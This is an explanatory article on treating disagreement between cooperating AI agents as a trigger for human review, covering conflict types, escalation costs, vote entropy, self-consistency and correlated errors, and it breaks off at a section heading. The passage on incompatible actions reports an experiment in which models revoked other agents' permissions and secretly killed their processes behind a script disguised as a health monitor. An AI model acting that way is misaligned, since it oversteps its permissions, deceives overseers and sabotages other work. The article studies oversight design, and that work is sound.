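# Disagreement between cooperating AI agents as a trigger for human review

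## What it means for AI agents in one workflow to disagree

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, together with the instructions and tools for doing one part of a task. Companies and researchers increasingly put several agents on a single job. For example, one agent reads the documents, another looks up the rules, and a third checks the result. Their outputs can conflict when they contribute to the same result. The system can then stop and ask a person, pick a winner by some rule, or drop one of the outputs and continue as though the agents had agreed.

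A workflow is a fixed or planned sequence of steps in which several agents contribute to one result. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a workflow of seven agents that the insurer uses in Australia to handle claims for food spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the process while a cyber agent oversees data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then summarises all these decisions for an employee, who decides on the payment. Such a design doesn't guarantee that the agents' outputs are consistent. For example, the fraud agent might flag a claim for which the payout agent has already calculated an amount. Because the employee receives a summary, they learn of an earlier conflict only if the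 summary mentions it.

*Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines "workflow" and "agent" more narrowly. A workflow follows code paths that a programmer set in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own steps and tools. The broader senses are more useful for studying conflict because outputs can contradict each other under either arrangement.

A panel is a group of agents or models that answer the same question so that a person or program can compare the answers. It may be three different models, or one model given three sets of instructions. Anthropic calls this pattern voting. In one of its examples, a panel reviews a piece of code for security holes, using a different prompt for each review. In another, a panel judges whether content is inappropriate, and the designer can balance false alarms against misses by changing the number of votes required.

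Agents can also clash because they work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each of several simulated users a separate agent and made the agents share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse than when one agent served everybody. The difficulty there is deciding whose wishes should prevail. Agents in one workflow share a task, so a conflict between them more often points to a mistake, missing information or an unclear instruction.

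### Four kinds of conflict

The causes of conflict between agents are fairly well known. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), a paper about power grids, lists misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial or differing information, divided authority and bad timing. But whoever designs the response sees a conflict's form before its cause, and four forms are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

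The simplest disagreement is when agents give different answers to the same question. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used three models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) to judge whether other agents had violated a policy. Even when the panel detected a violation, the models did not always agree on which policy the agent had violated, so the paper recorded any policy that at least two of them had marked. Two human annotators who judged a sample from one of the same benchmarks agreed on 27 of 30 runs. Reasonable judges can differ on some questions, so a split among models does not necessarily mean that one of them has malfunctioned.

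Agents can also disagree by taking incompatible actions, even though each action may be sensible alone. The Chinese technology journalist 一水 (2026), in *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which three agents were each told to rewrite the same code in a different programming language. The model Mythos prepared to revoke the other agents' permissions. In the same position, Opus 4.8 wrote a script that repeatedly found and killed the other agents' processes, and disguised it as a system health monitor. Better information would not have helped the agents, because no outcome could have satisfied all three instructions. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they meet as peers with their own goals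 and no clear hierarchy.

Agents may also have different records of the state of the world. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system called STORM that detects this in shared code. STORM records which version of each file an agent has read. When the agent tries to write, STORM compares those versions with the current ones. If another agent has changed the target file since then, STORM rejects the write and returns the current state, and the agent tries again from there. A person has nothing to judge in this case, because the conflict disappears once both agents have the same facts.

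Stale or scattered records can still cause a project to fail. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that Anthropic's early attempts at a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The team solved this with a shared graph of the statements still to prove and a separate file for each statement. A later team of 1,000 agents used a shared database to claim tasks and log finished work, and reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that users of open-source agent systems reported actions being processed in an unexpected order, which can leave agents with inconsistent context. Most of the problems it catalogued came from weak coordination rather than the limits of any single agent.

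The remaining kind is a checking agent's objection to another agent's work. In the arrangement that Anthropic calls evaluator-optimizer, one model writes a response and another evaluates it, in a loop. The checker may reject a translation without being able to supply a better one, so there may be no competing answers to vote on. Checkers also fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica, 2025) presents more than 1,600 annotated records of multi-agent runs and sorts the failures into 14 types under three headings, one of which is task verification. An objection is therefore a reason to look at the work again, but it can be as mistaken as the work itself.

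### What each response costs when it is the wrong one

Escalation means stopping the automated process and passing the case to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models a single agent's choice as a trade-off between the reviewer's labour and the loss from a wrong decision that goes through. Errors spread at scale if the agent fails to escalate when it is wrong, but escalating every case saves none of the work the agent was meant to replace.

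Besides costing reviewers' wages, needless escalations delay cases and can make reviewers less attentive. A respondent to the developer survey in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported workflows that stalled waiting for human input because of incorrectly programmed escalation logic. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, describes how a high volume of reviews erodes scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex. If that account is right, each unnecessary case makes reviewers slightly more likely to miss a problem in a case that does need review. When there are too many escalations, the paper proposes narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver.

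Companies already escalate only certain types of cases to people. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025 and sent claims to experts when the system was uncertain. In Australia, it sends spoiled-food claims that it might refuse to experienced claims handlers.

Automatic resolution means choosing between conflicting outputs by a rule, a vote, a check or another model. Examples include STORM's reject-and-retry procedure and the two-out-of-three rule for policy violations. When the choice is wrong, the mistake takes full effect, and a rule will repeat it in similar cases. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which describes a system for human approvals in AI workflows, uses the term "over-broad automation" for one version of this problem, in which a rule is applied beyond the cases that its verifier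 checked. The system records which rule settled each case, so that people can trace a later disagreement to its source. Votes can also go wrong, as in the Anthropic experiments, where 一水 reports that agents followed the majority and ignored a minority that held the key evidence.

Suppression means dropping one of the conflicting outputs so that nobody downstream sees the conflict. The same answer may go forward as under automatic resolution, but nobody can later find out that the agents disagreed or why one side won. Suppression is often unintended, as when a summary leaves out an objection or a program reads only the first answer that arrives. The habit is easy to acquire because dropping an output does no harm when it is noise, but when the dropped output is correct, the organisation suffers the effects of the error and loses its best clue that an error occurred.

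### Two units detect a fault, three can outvote one

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. An old rule of navigation is to carry one chronometer or three, never two. If two clocks show different times, the captain knows that at least one is wrong but cannot tell which.

*Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes four identical computers that received the same data and performed the same flight-critical calculations. In each cycle, every computer added up its critical outputs and sent the sum to the others, which compared it bit by bit with their own. A computer voted against another after two successive mismatches. Two votes against the same computer lit a failure signal on the crew's panel.

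With only two computers left, the comparison could still detect a disagreement but could no longer show which computer had failed, so the computers had to rely on self-tests. Sklaroff calculated that if those tests caught a failure only half the time, the pair was no more reliable than one computer.

With three units, a majority vote is possible. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated how much this improves reliability. Let R be the probability that one unit works. The majority is right if all three work, with probability R³, or if exactly one fails, with probability 3R²(1 − R), for a total of 3R² − 2R³. For R = 0.9 the total is 0.972, so the failure rate drops from 10% to 2.8%. Voting helps only if each unit works more than half the time, and below R = 0.5 it makes failure more likely. The formula also assumes that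 the units fail independently, an assumption that even programs written by separate teams have violated.

NASA's *Redundancy* shows why a system that resolves disagreements by vote should also report them. In the Saturn V rocket's computer, voting circuits disregarded whichever of three inputs differed from the other two. A separate circuit, the disagreement detector, signalled the ground equipment whenever the inputs were not identical. Without it, a broken unit could have gone unnoticed through the checks before launch because the vote masked its errors. The system would then have needed both remaining units to work. If each unit had a reliability of R = 0.9, the probability of both working would have been 0.81, worse than for a single unit. The voter alone would have suppressed the disagreement, but adding the detector meant that the computer could resolve it automatically and the engineers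 still learned of the fault.

A mismatch between two language-model agents is weaker evidence of a fault than a mismatch between the Shuttle's computers. Identical computers with identical inputs should produce identical bits, so a persistent mismatch means a fault. Even so, the Shuttle's computers had to synchronise, because machines working from slightly different data can produce different outputs even when none of them is faulty. Language-model agents lack this shared baseline and may word the same conclusion differently, or give different answers to a question on which experts also disagree.

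### Ten thousand insurance claims

For example, suppose a workflow decides whether to pay or refuse each of 10,000 insurance claims. Agents A, B and C each judge every claim, and each is wrong on 10% of them. Wrongly paying or wrongly refusing a claim costs 500, and a human review costs 12. The example assumes for now that the reviewer is always right and that the agents err independently, though neither assumption holds in practice.

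One agent would make 1,000 wrong decisions, at a cost of 500,000. Adding a second agent and tossing a coin whenever the two disagree would not reduce that number. They would disagree on 1,800 claims, and the coin toss would pick the wrong decision on 900 of them. Both agents would be wrong on another 100 claims, so the total would still be 1,000. With three agents, the claims divide as follows.

| Agents that are wrong | Claims | What the panel shows | Result of a majority vote |
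|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,290 | Agreement | Right |
| One | 2,430 | Two against one | Right |
| Two | 270 | Two against one | Wrong |
| All three | 10 | Agreement | Wrong |

The vote leaves 280 errors, the 2.8% that the formula gives. But on the 2,700 claims where the panel splits, the majority is wrong 270 times, or 10%. On those claims it is no more accurate than one agent, because two opposing answers cancel out and leave only the third.

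In one such claim, a householder asks for the cost of a kitchen floor after a pipe burst. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. A and B accept the account on the claim form and answer "pay". C answers "refuse" and cites a line in the plumber's invoice about long-standing corrosion.

Under escalation, a reviewer receives the claim, the three answers and C's reason, and reads the invoice. This costs 12 whoever is right. Under automatic resolution by majority, the claim is paid and C's answer stays on file. If there is a 10% chance that paying is a mistake, the expected loss is 50, about four times the cost of the review, though an auditor could later find C's note and see what A and B had missed. Under suppression, the claim is also paid, with the same expected loss, but the file records only the decision to pay. If C was right, A and B will keep missing corrosion in plumbers' invoices,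 and nobody will have a reason to check their work.

If the invoice had arrived after A and B gave their answers, the three agents would have been working from different records. The cheapest response would then be to run A and B again on the complete file before spending 12 on a person's time.

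## Measuring disagreement between agents

A workflow must detect conflicts before it can send them to a person. It usually has to rank them too, because reviewers don't have time for every small difference. A disagreement signal is a number or category computed from the agents' outputs that describes how, or how much, they conflict. Some signals need only the final answers, while others also use repeated answers, confidence ratings or written reasons, which take more work to collect.

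### Counting votes

Vote share is the fraction of agents that gave the most common answer. If four of five agents blame a leak on a burst pipe and one blames corrosion, the vote share is 0.8. This measure is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores how the minority divides. If three agents blame a burst pipe, the vote share is 0.6 whether the other two both blame corrosion or one blames corrosion and the other a faulty repair.

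Vote entropy uses the whole distribution of votes. If pᵢ is the fraction of agents that chose answer i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. It is 0 when all the agents agree and 1 when the votes split evenly between two answers. A 4–1 split gives −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. A 3–2 split gives 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

| Votes of five agents | Vote share | Vote entropy (bits) | Entropy as a share of the maximum, two possible answers | Entropy as a share of the maximum, four possible answers |
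|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 1.37 | – | 0.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.4 | 1.52 | – | 0.76 |

On a yes-or-no question, entropy ranks cases in the same order as the majority's vote share, so it adds nothing. It is also coarse in this case, since five agents can produce only three values. Entropy is more useful when there are many possible answers and it matters whether the minority agrees on one answer or is split among several.

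The measure comes from research on reducing the human labour needed to train models. In query by committee, a method from 1992, a program keeps several versions of a model and asks a person to label only the examples on which the versions disagree. In *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (first published in 1999), Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011) used vote entropy to choose these examples, dividing it by its largest possible value so that it ran from 0 to 1. When they trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the method substantially reduced the number of examples that people had to annotate. They used disagreement to direct human effort, as a review trigger does, but their aim was to improve training rather than to catch errors.

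Dividing entropy by its maximum affects which cases pass a threshold. The same 4–1 vote scores 0.72 on a yes-or-no question and 0.36 on a question with four options. The threshold can also depend on the number of agents. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) end a discussion between agents once the entropy of their votes falls below H_max(1 − e^(−0.14n)), where n is the number of agents and H_max is the largest possible entropy. For a four-option question, the threshold is 0.69 bits with three agents and 1.01 bits with five. A 2–1 split among three agents, at 0.92 bits, keeps the discussion going, while a 3–2 split among five, at 0.97 bits, ends it. Bilgin, Sami and Licato chose the constant 0.14 because it gave the best accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions, so it isn't a general standard for acceptable disagreement.

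### Asking one model many times

A workflow with only one model can still hold a vote by asking the same question repeatedly, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Self-consistency is the share of these answers that match the most common one. It measures how stable the model's answer is, not how likely the answer is to be right, because a model with a firm misconception will repeat it.

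In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how much self-consistency and correctness can diverge. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and collected 50 answers to each question they were assigned, 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Ding then correlated self-consistency with whether the majority answer was correct.

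The rank correlation was positive for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was stronger on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison, probably because a model that is guessing is much more likely to repeat an answer many times when choosing from GPQA's four letters than from AIME's thousand numbers.

Self-consistency was most misleading for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On GPQA, at least 80% of its answers agreed with each other in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. A company that sent only cases with self-consistency below 0.8 to human review would have automated about three quarters of GPT-4.1's answers, and nearly half of those would have been wrong.

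Some of this agreement came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same answer content on only 56% of them, so its choices depended partly on the option letters. Shuffling the options between repetitions would reveal this dependence without requiring more samples.

Taking more samples would not have solved the problem, because if a model prefers a wrong answer, asking it 500 times instead of 50 only measures that preference more precisely. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data by simulating a model that has a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question and draws every sample independently. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in runs where the majority was wrong. The same pattern was stronger in five newer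 models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They conclude that agreement is evidence of varying strength, not proof that an answer is correct.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the 48% error rate should not be applied to current systems. A model that answers nearly all GPQA questions correctly cannot have such a high error rate on that test. Ding's smaller test of newer Claude models suggests that the relationship between agreement and accuracy also varies from model to model. On 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 but 36% of the time for the larger Opus 4.7. Anyone using self-consistency as a trigger therefore has to test it on their own model and task. Self-consistency is more dependable for saving computation. Ding calculated that stopping as soon as a consensus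 emerged would have used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

Comparing different models can reveal errors that asking one model repeatedly misses. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers differed from one another (self-consistency) and then how much further they were from other models' answers. They scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of short factual questions, adding the comparison between models raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

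Comparing the agents' answers helped most on questions with one right answer. Two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, so on tasks like summarization the comparison often flagged acceptable work. It also misses a mistake when the other models make the same one, which is likely if they learned from similar data.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer, so the second model does not need to write its own. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 pairs of models. It requires access to the second model's word probabilities, which some commercial providers do not offer.

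### Deciding when two written answers are the same

A program can measure disagreement on multiple-choice questions by counting letters, but it first has to group written answers by meaning. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada and replies "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Comparing the text character by character gives four different answers and an entropy of 2 bits. But two of the replies mean Toronto, so the entropy over meanings is 1.5 bits. That is still high, and all four replies are wrong.

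This measure is called semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how to collect several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy from the share of answers in each group. A smaller language model forms the groups by checking whether two answers imply each other. "The pipe burst on Tuesday" implies "The pipe burst", but the second doesn't imply the first, so they go into separate groups. The method works for answers from a panel as well as repeated answers from one model. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) points out that for multiple-choice questions, the method reduces to counting how many answers chose each letter.

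Grouping answers by comparing each pair takes work, because ten answers form 45 pairs. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also argues that this method gives little insight into why two answers were grouped together. It proposes converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouping answers whose numbers are close. This is easier to inspect, but closeness in meaning can be a poor guide when details matter. "Pay 500" and "pay 5,000" are nearly the same sentence, but the difference matters to an insurer.

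Another option is to have a language model decide whether answers match. Under the instructions reproduced in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the model should accept aliases, abbreviations and spelling variants as the same answer, but not different dates, numbers or names, or answers that only partly overlap. Rules like these partly determine how many conflicts a workflow will report. If two agents calculate payouts of 1,200 and 1,205, the rule about numbers creates a conflict that few companies would pay someone to review. Measuring the spread, for example with the standard deviation, is more sensible for amounts and scores.

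However well the grouping works, semantic entropy, like self-consistency, can miss errors that a model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the values overlapped so much that AUROC was only 0.58. The model had learned the misconceptions and stated them consistently.

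### Asking agents how sure they are

Votes give the same weight to a guess and a firm conclusion. Designers can ask each agent to rate its confidence as well, as Bilgin and colleagues did with a scale from 1 to 5. A 3–2 split in which the minority is sure and the majority is guessing would then look different from one in which the majority is sure.

Models are not very good at rating their own confidence. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes how the certainty of a model's wording can fail to match how much its answers vary, so a reader may see a confident statement that the model would contradict if asked again. Ding tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions and found that stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for self-consistency, though with so few questions the difference could be chance.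 Ding could extract a usable rating for only 39 of those questions, and for only 3 questions on AIME. The AIME ratings averaged 92%, although most of the model's answers on that test were wrong.

Some systems instead calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how such measures perform when agents have read each other's answers. They first applied existing methods to the final output of two multi-agent systems, using the older models GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. Semantic entropy was no better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.49, while the probability of the words in the final answer reached 0.62 and 0.63. Averaging the word probabilities across all agents' responses in every round raised AUROC to 0.71 and 0.70. Adjusting each agent's confidence for that of the agents it had read raised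 it further, to 0.74 and 0.75. Including the intermediate answers brought a larger gain than the adjustment did, which is a reason for a workflow to keep those answers.

### Separating agents' doubts from their disagreement

A panel can be uncertain because each agent is unsure or because confident agents contradict each other. If every agent gives a probability for each possible answer, a standard formula separates these two situations. For M agents with probability distributions p₁ to p_M and an average distribution p̄:

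- Total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the average
- Agents' own uncertainty = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ), the average of their entropies
- Disagreement = total uncertainty − agents' own uncertainty

The last quantity is also known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when all the agents give identical probabilities, however unsure they are.

If every agent on a panel gives a 50% chance that a claim is valid, the average is 50% and total uncertainty is 1 bit. Both figures are the same for a panel where half the agents say 99% and half say 1%. Disagreement is the total minus the agents' average individual uncertainty. In the first panel, each agent's own uncertainty is also 1 bit, so disagreement is zero. In the second, each agent's own uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so disagreement is 0.92 bits.

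| Probabilities given by the agents | Total | Own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 99%, half 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Half 55%, half 45% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the first panel, no agent has evidence either way, and a human reviewer with the same file might do no better, so the useful response is to look for more information. In the second panel, half the agents are badly wrong about something, and a reviewer who compares their reasons has a good chance of finding the mistake.

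The third row is adapted from Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's coin-tossing example. If each agent must vote for the likelier outcome, this panel splits evenly and vote entropy is at its maximum, even though the agents hold almost the same view. Votes exaggerate small differences near the decision boundary, so an escalation rule based on votes will send reviewers some cases on which the agents hardly disagree.

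Research on neural networks popularized averaging several models' probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended training five networks on the same data from different random starting points. The averaged predictions became less certain on unfamiliar kinds of input. With language models, designers can sample each model repeatedly and use each answer's share of the samples as its probability. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) does this for computer programs, grouping them by meaning. If each model keeps producing the same faulty program, but the programs differ between models, every model looks certain on its own while the disagreement term is high.

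Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the formula's mathematics but doubt that its parts measure what people think they do. They argue that a measure of missing knowledge should be at its maximum when agents' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, because the panel then seems to know nothing, but the disagreement term is only about 0.28 bits. They also point out that the agents' own uncertainty is calculated from beliefs that may be wrong. The split is therefore safer for ranking cases than for diagnosing the source of their uncertainty.

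The meaning of disagreement also depends on how the agents differ. In a panel of different models, disagreement suggests that some of them lack knowledge. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which one model answers several clarified readings of the same question. The same formula then measures how ambiguous the question is, and a better model would not remove the disagreement. Panels often vary both the model and the instructions, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) partly addresses this problem in image recognition by comparing disagreement within families of models with disagreement between them. A panel with two models from each of several companies could allow the same comparison.

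### Comparing the agents' reasons

Two agents can reach opposite verdicts from the same considerations, or the same verdict for unrelated reasons. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether comparing agents' reasons as well as their verdicts helps to choose cases for human review. They used a content moderation task, which involved deciding whether to keep or remove comments on a platform.

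Wawer and Chudziak set up five agents with the same model, GPT-5.4 Nano, and gave each a different priority: preventing harm, understanding context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression or following the law. Each agent returned a verdict and a written justification. A program converted the justifications into embeddings and averaged the similarity of all ten pairs. Reasons counted as similar if the average was at least 0.72, a threshold they chose using 200 separate comments. Verdicts counted as agreement if at least four of the five agents (80%) gave the same one. Combining the two measures gives four states, and the 1,000 test comments were distributed among them as follows.

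| State | Verdicts | Reasons | Comments | Average disagreement among human annotators (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Same | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Same | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Different | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |

The comments came from a public hate speech dataset that keeps each annotator's ratings. The test was to identify the quarter of comments on which the annotators disagreed most. The four-state method achieved an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy, 0.68 for the similarity of reasons alone and 0.61 for stated confidence. A program trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement did about as well, at 0.73.

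Vote entropy was at a disadvantage here because it could not rank 762 of the 1,000 comments against each other. With two verdicts and five agents, every case outside the agreement states is a 3–2 split, so these comments all had the same vote entropy, 0.97 bits. The agents' reasons allowed finer distinctions among them.

Escalating both disagreement states would also create a practical problem, because a platform would have to send 762 of every 1,000 such comments to human reviewers. Only about 24% of the comments in the test would have been handled automatically, though the sample was stratified and ordinary traffic may contain a different share of contested comments. Escalating only the convergent disagreements would reduce the number sent to reviewers to 127 per 1,000, but would miss many comments that also divided the annotators.

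The advantage depended on giving the agents different instructions. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five agents identical prompts and varied only the randomness, the method's F1 score fell from 0.59 to 0.50, slightly below the score from similarity alone. F1 combines the share of contested comments the method finds with the share of its alarms that are justified. With the original prompts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3 gave results close to those of GPT-5.4 Nano.

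It is less certain that four states are better than two. Earlier in 2026, Wawer and Chudziak, in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, tried the method on 600 comments with another model, DeepSeek-V3. Human disagreement averaged 0.81 on comments where the agents showed convergent disagreement and 0.76 where they showed divergent disagreement, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using dissimilar reasons as the only trigger found more of the contested comments (92%) but raised more false alarms. A platform that considers a missed case worse than an unnecessary review might prefer this simpler signal.

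The study measured whether disagreement among agents predicts disagreement among people. It had no answer key, so it did not measure whether agents' disagreement predicts errors. Its AUROC of 0.72 therefore cannot be compared with the 0.70 that Hamidieh and colleagues obtained on factual questions, and it is not evidence that the four states would detect a wrongly calculated payout.

### Conflicts of fact and conflicts of value

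A conflict between agents is factual if evidence could settle it, even if nobody has found that evidence yet. For example, agents might disagree about whether a pipe burst suddenly or corroded over months when the plumber's invoice is missing. In a conflict of value, the agents could agree on all the facts and still recommend different decisions because they rank the considerations differently. They might agree that a householder reported a leak a week late because she was in hospital, but one agent gives priority to the deadline and another to fairness.

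Wawer and Chudziak suggest that when agents give similar reasons but reach opposite verdicts, this may be a sign of a value conflict, though they don't treat it as proof. One of their examples is a comment accusing "these people" of destroying everything. The agents noticed the same hostile language and political context, but those concerned with harm and community norms wanted to remove the comment, while those concerned with free expression and the law wanted to keep it. This looks like a value conflict, but more context might have settled the disagreement, since the comment doesn't identify "these people" and the rest of the conversation is missing. The written justifications may also be rationalisations that had little influence on the verdicts.

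Value conflicts can point to a fault in the rules rather than in an agent. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values. In one, a user asked for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its costs. Twelve models responded, and another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

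The researchers then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for its models. All five failed the check in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. Some of these cases exposed contradictions in the rules. For instance, one principle required models to assume good intentions, while another restricted dangerous information, so a model broke a rule whether it gave the information or withheld it.

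The three models that performed the checks often disagreed as well. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one checker marked the response as inaccurate because it left out established theories. Another found no violation because everything in the response was true. The rules were unclear about whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

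A reviewer resolving a conflict of fact needs the evidence and enough expertise to assess it, and a correct decision settles the case. A conflict of value instead requires a reviewer with the authority to decide which consideration comes first. A majority vote is a poor substitute for that authority, because whoever writes the agents' prompts can effectively decide the outcome. If three of five agents have instructions to prioritise safety, for example, the panel will tend to favour safety.

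Rerunning the agents on the complete file, as with the late invoice, can remove conflicts caused by missing facts. Giving all the agents the same order of priorities is a similar check for conflicts of value. If their verdicts then match, and reverse when the priorities are reversed, the dispute is probably about values. Neither check is conclusive, because agents can also change their answers at random, but the results help the reviewer see what needs deciding. If the same value conflict keeps recurring, the person who writes the rules is the one who can resolve it.

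## Errors that agents share and disagreement does not reveal

When every agent gives the same wrong answer, the votes look the same as when every agent is right. Vote share is 1, entropy is 0, and a system that escalates only disagreements does not send the case to human review. Unanimous errors were rare in the example of 10,000 insurance claims because the agents were assumed to err independently. Real agents often have similar training data, files and instructions, so they tend to err on the same cases. Error correlation measures how much more often they do so than they would if their errors were independent.

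### How often two agents are wrong together

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two agents. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share p₁p₂ of cases. To allow for correlation, record each agent's result on a case as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. An agent's results then have mean p and variance p(1 − p). The covariance between two agents' results is the share of cases on which both are wrong, minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives:

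P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate two sources of shared error. The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that any two imperfect agents would have by chance. The rest is the extra overlap from failing on the same cases.

On a yes-or-no question, agent 2 exposes an error by agent 1 whenever agent 2 is right. The share of agent 1's errors that agent 2 exposes is therefore:

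1 − P(both wrong) / p₁

If both agents have the same error rate p, this simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

Agents A and B each decide 10% of the claims wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of claims. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of claims. The table uses the earlier costs of 500 for a wrong decision and 12 for a review, and the earlier assumption that the reviewer is always right.

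| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed claims | 1,800 | 1,080 |
| A's errors that B exposes | 900 of 1,000 | 540 of 1,000 |
| Claims on which both are wrong | 100 | 460 |
| Error rate among agreed claims | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Cost of reviewing disputes | 21,600 | 12,960 |
| Loss from hidden errors | 50,000 | 230,000 |

Correlation shortens the review queue by 40% and more than quadruples the number of hidden errors. The company saves 8,640 on reviews and loses another 180,000 to wrong decisions. At ρ = 1, the agents would make all 1,000 errors together and the queue would be empty.

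A shrinking queue sometimes means that the agents have improved, but it can also mean that they share more of their errors. Two agents with independent errors and error rates of 5.7% would also dispute 1,080 claims, but they would share only 33 errors. A manager can't tell this pair from the pair with 460 hidden errors by the length of the queue, so somebody has to find the right answers to some of the claims on which the agents agree.

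### Separately written programs that failed together

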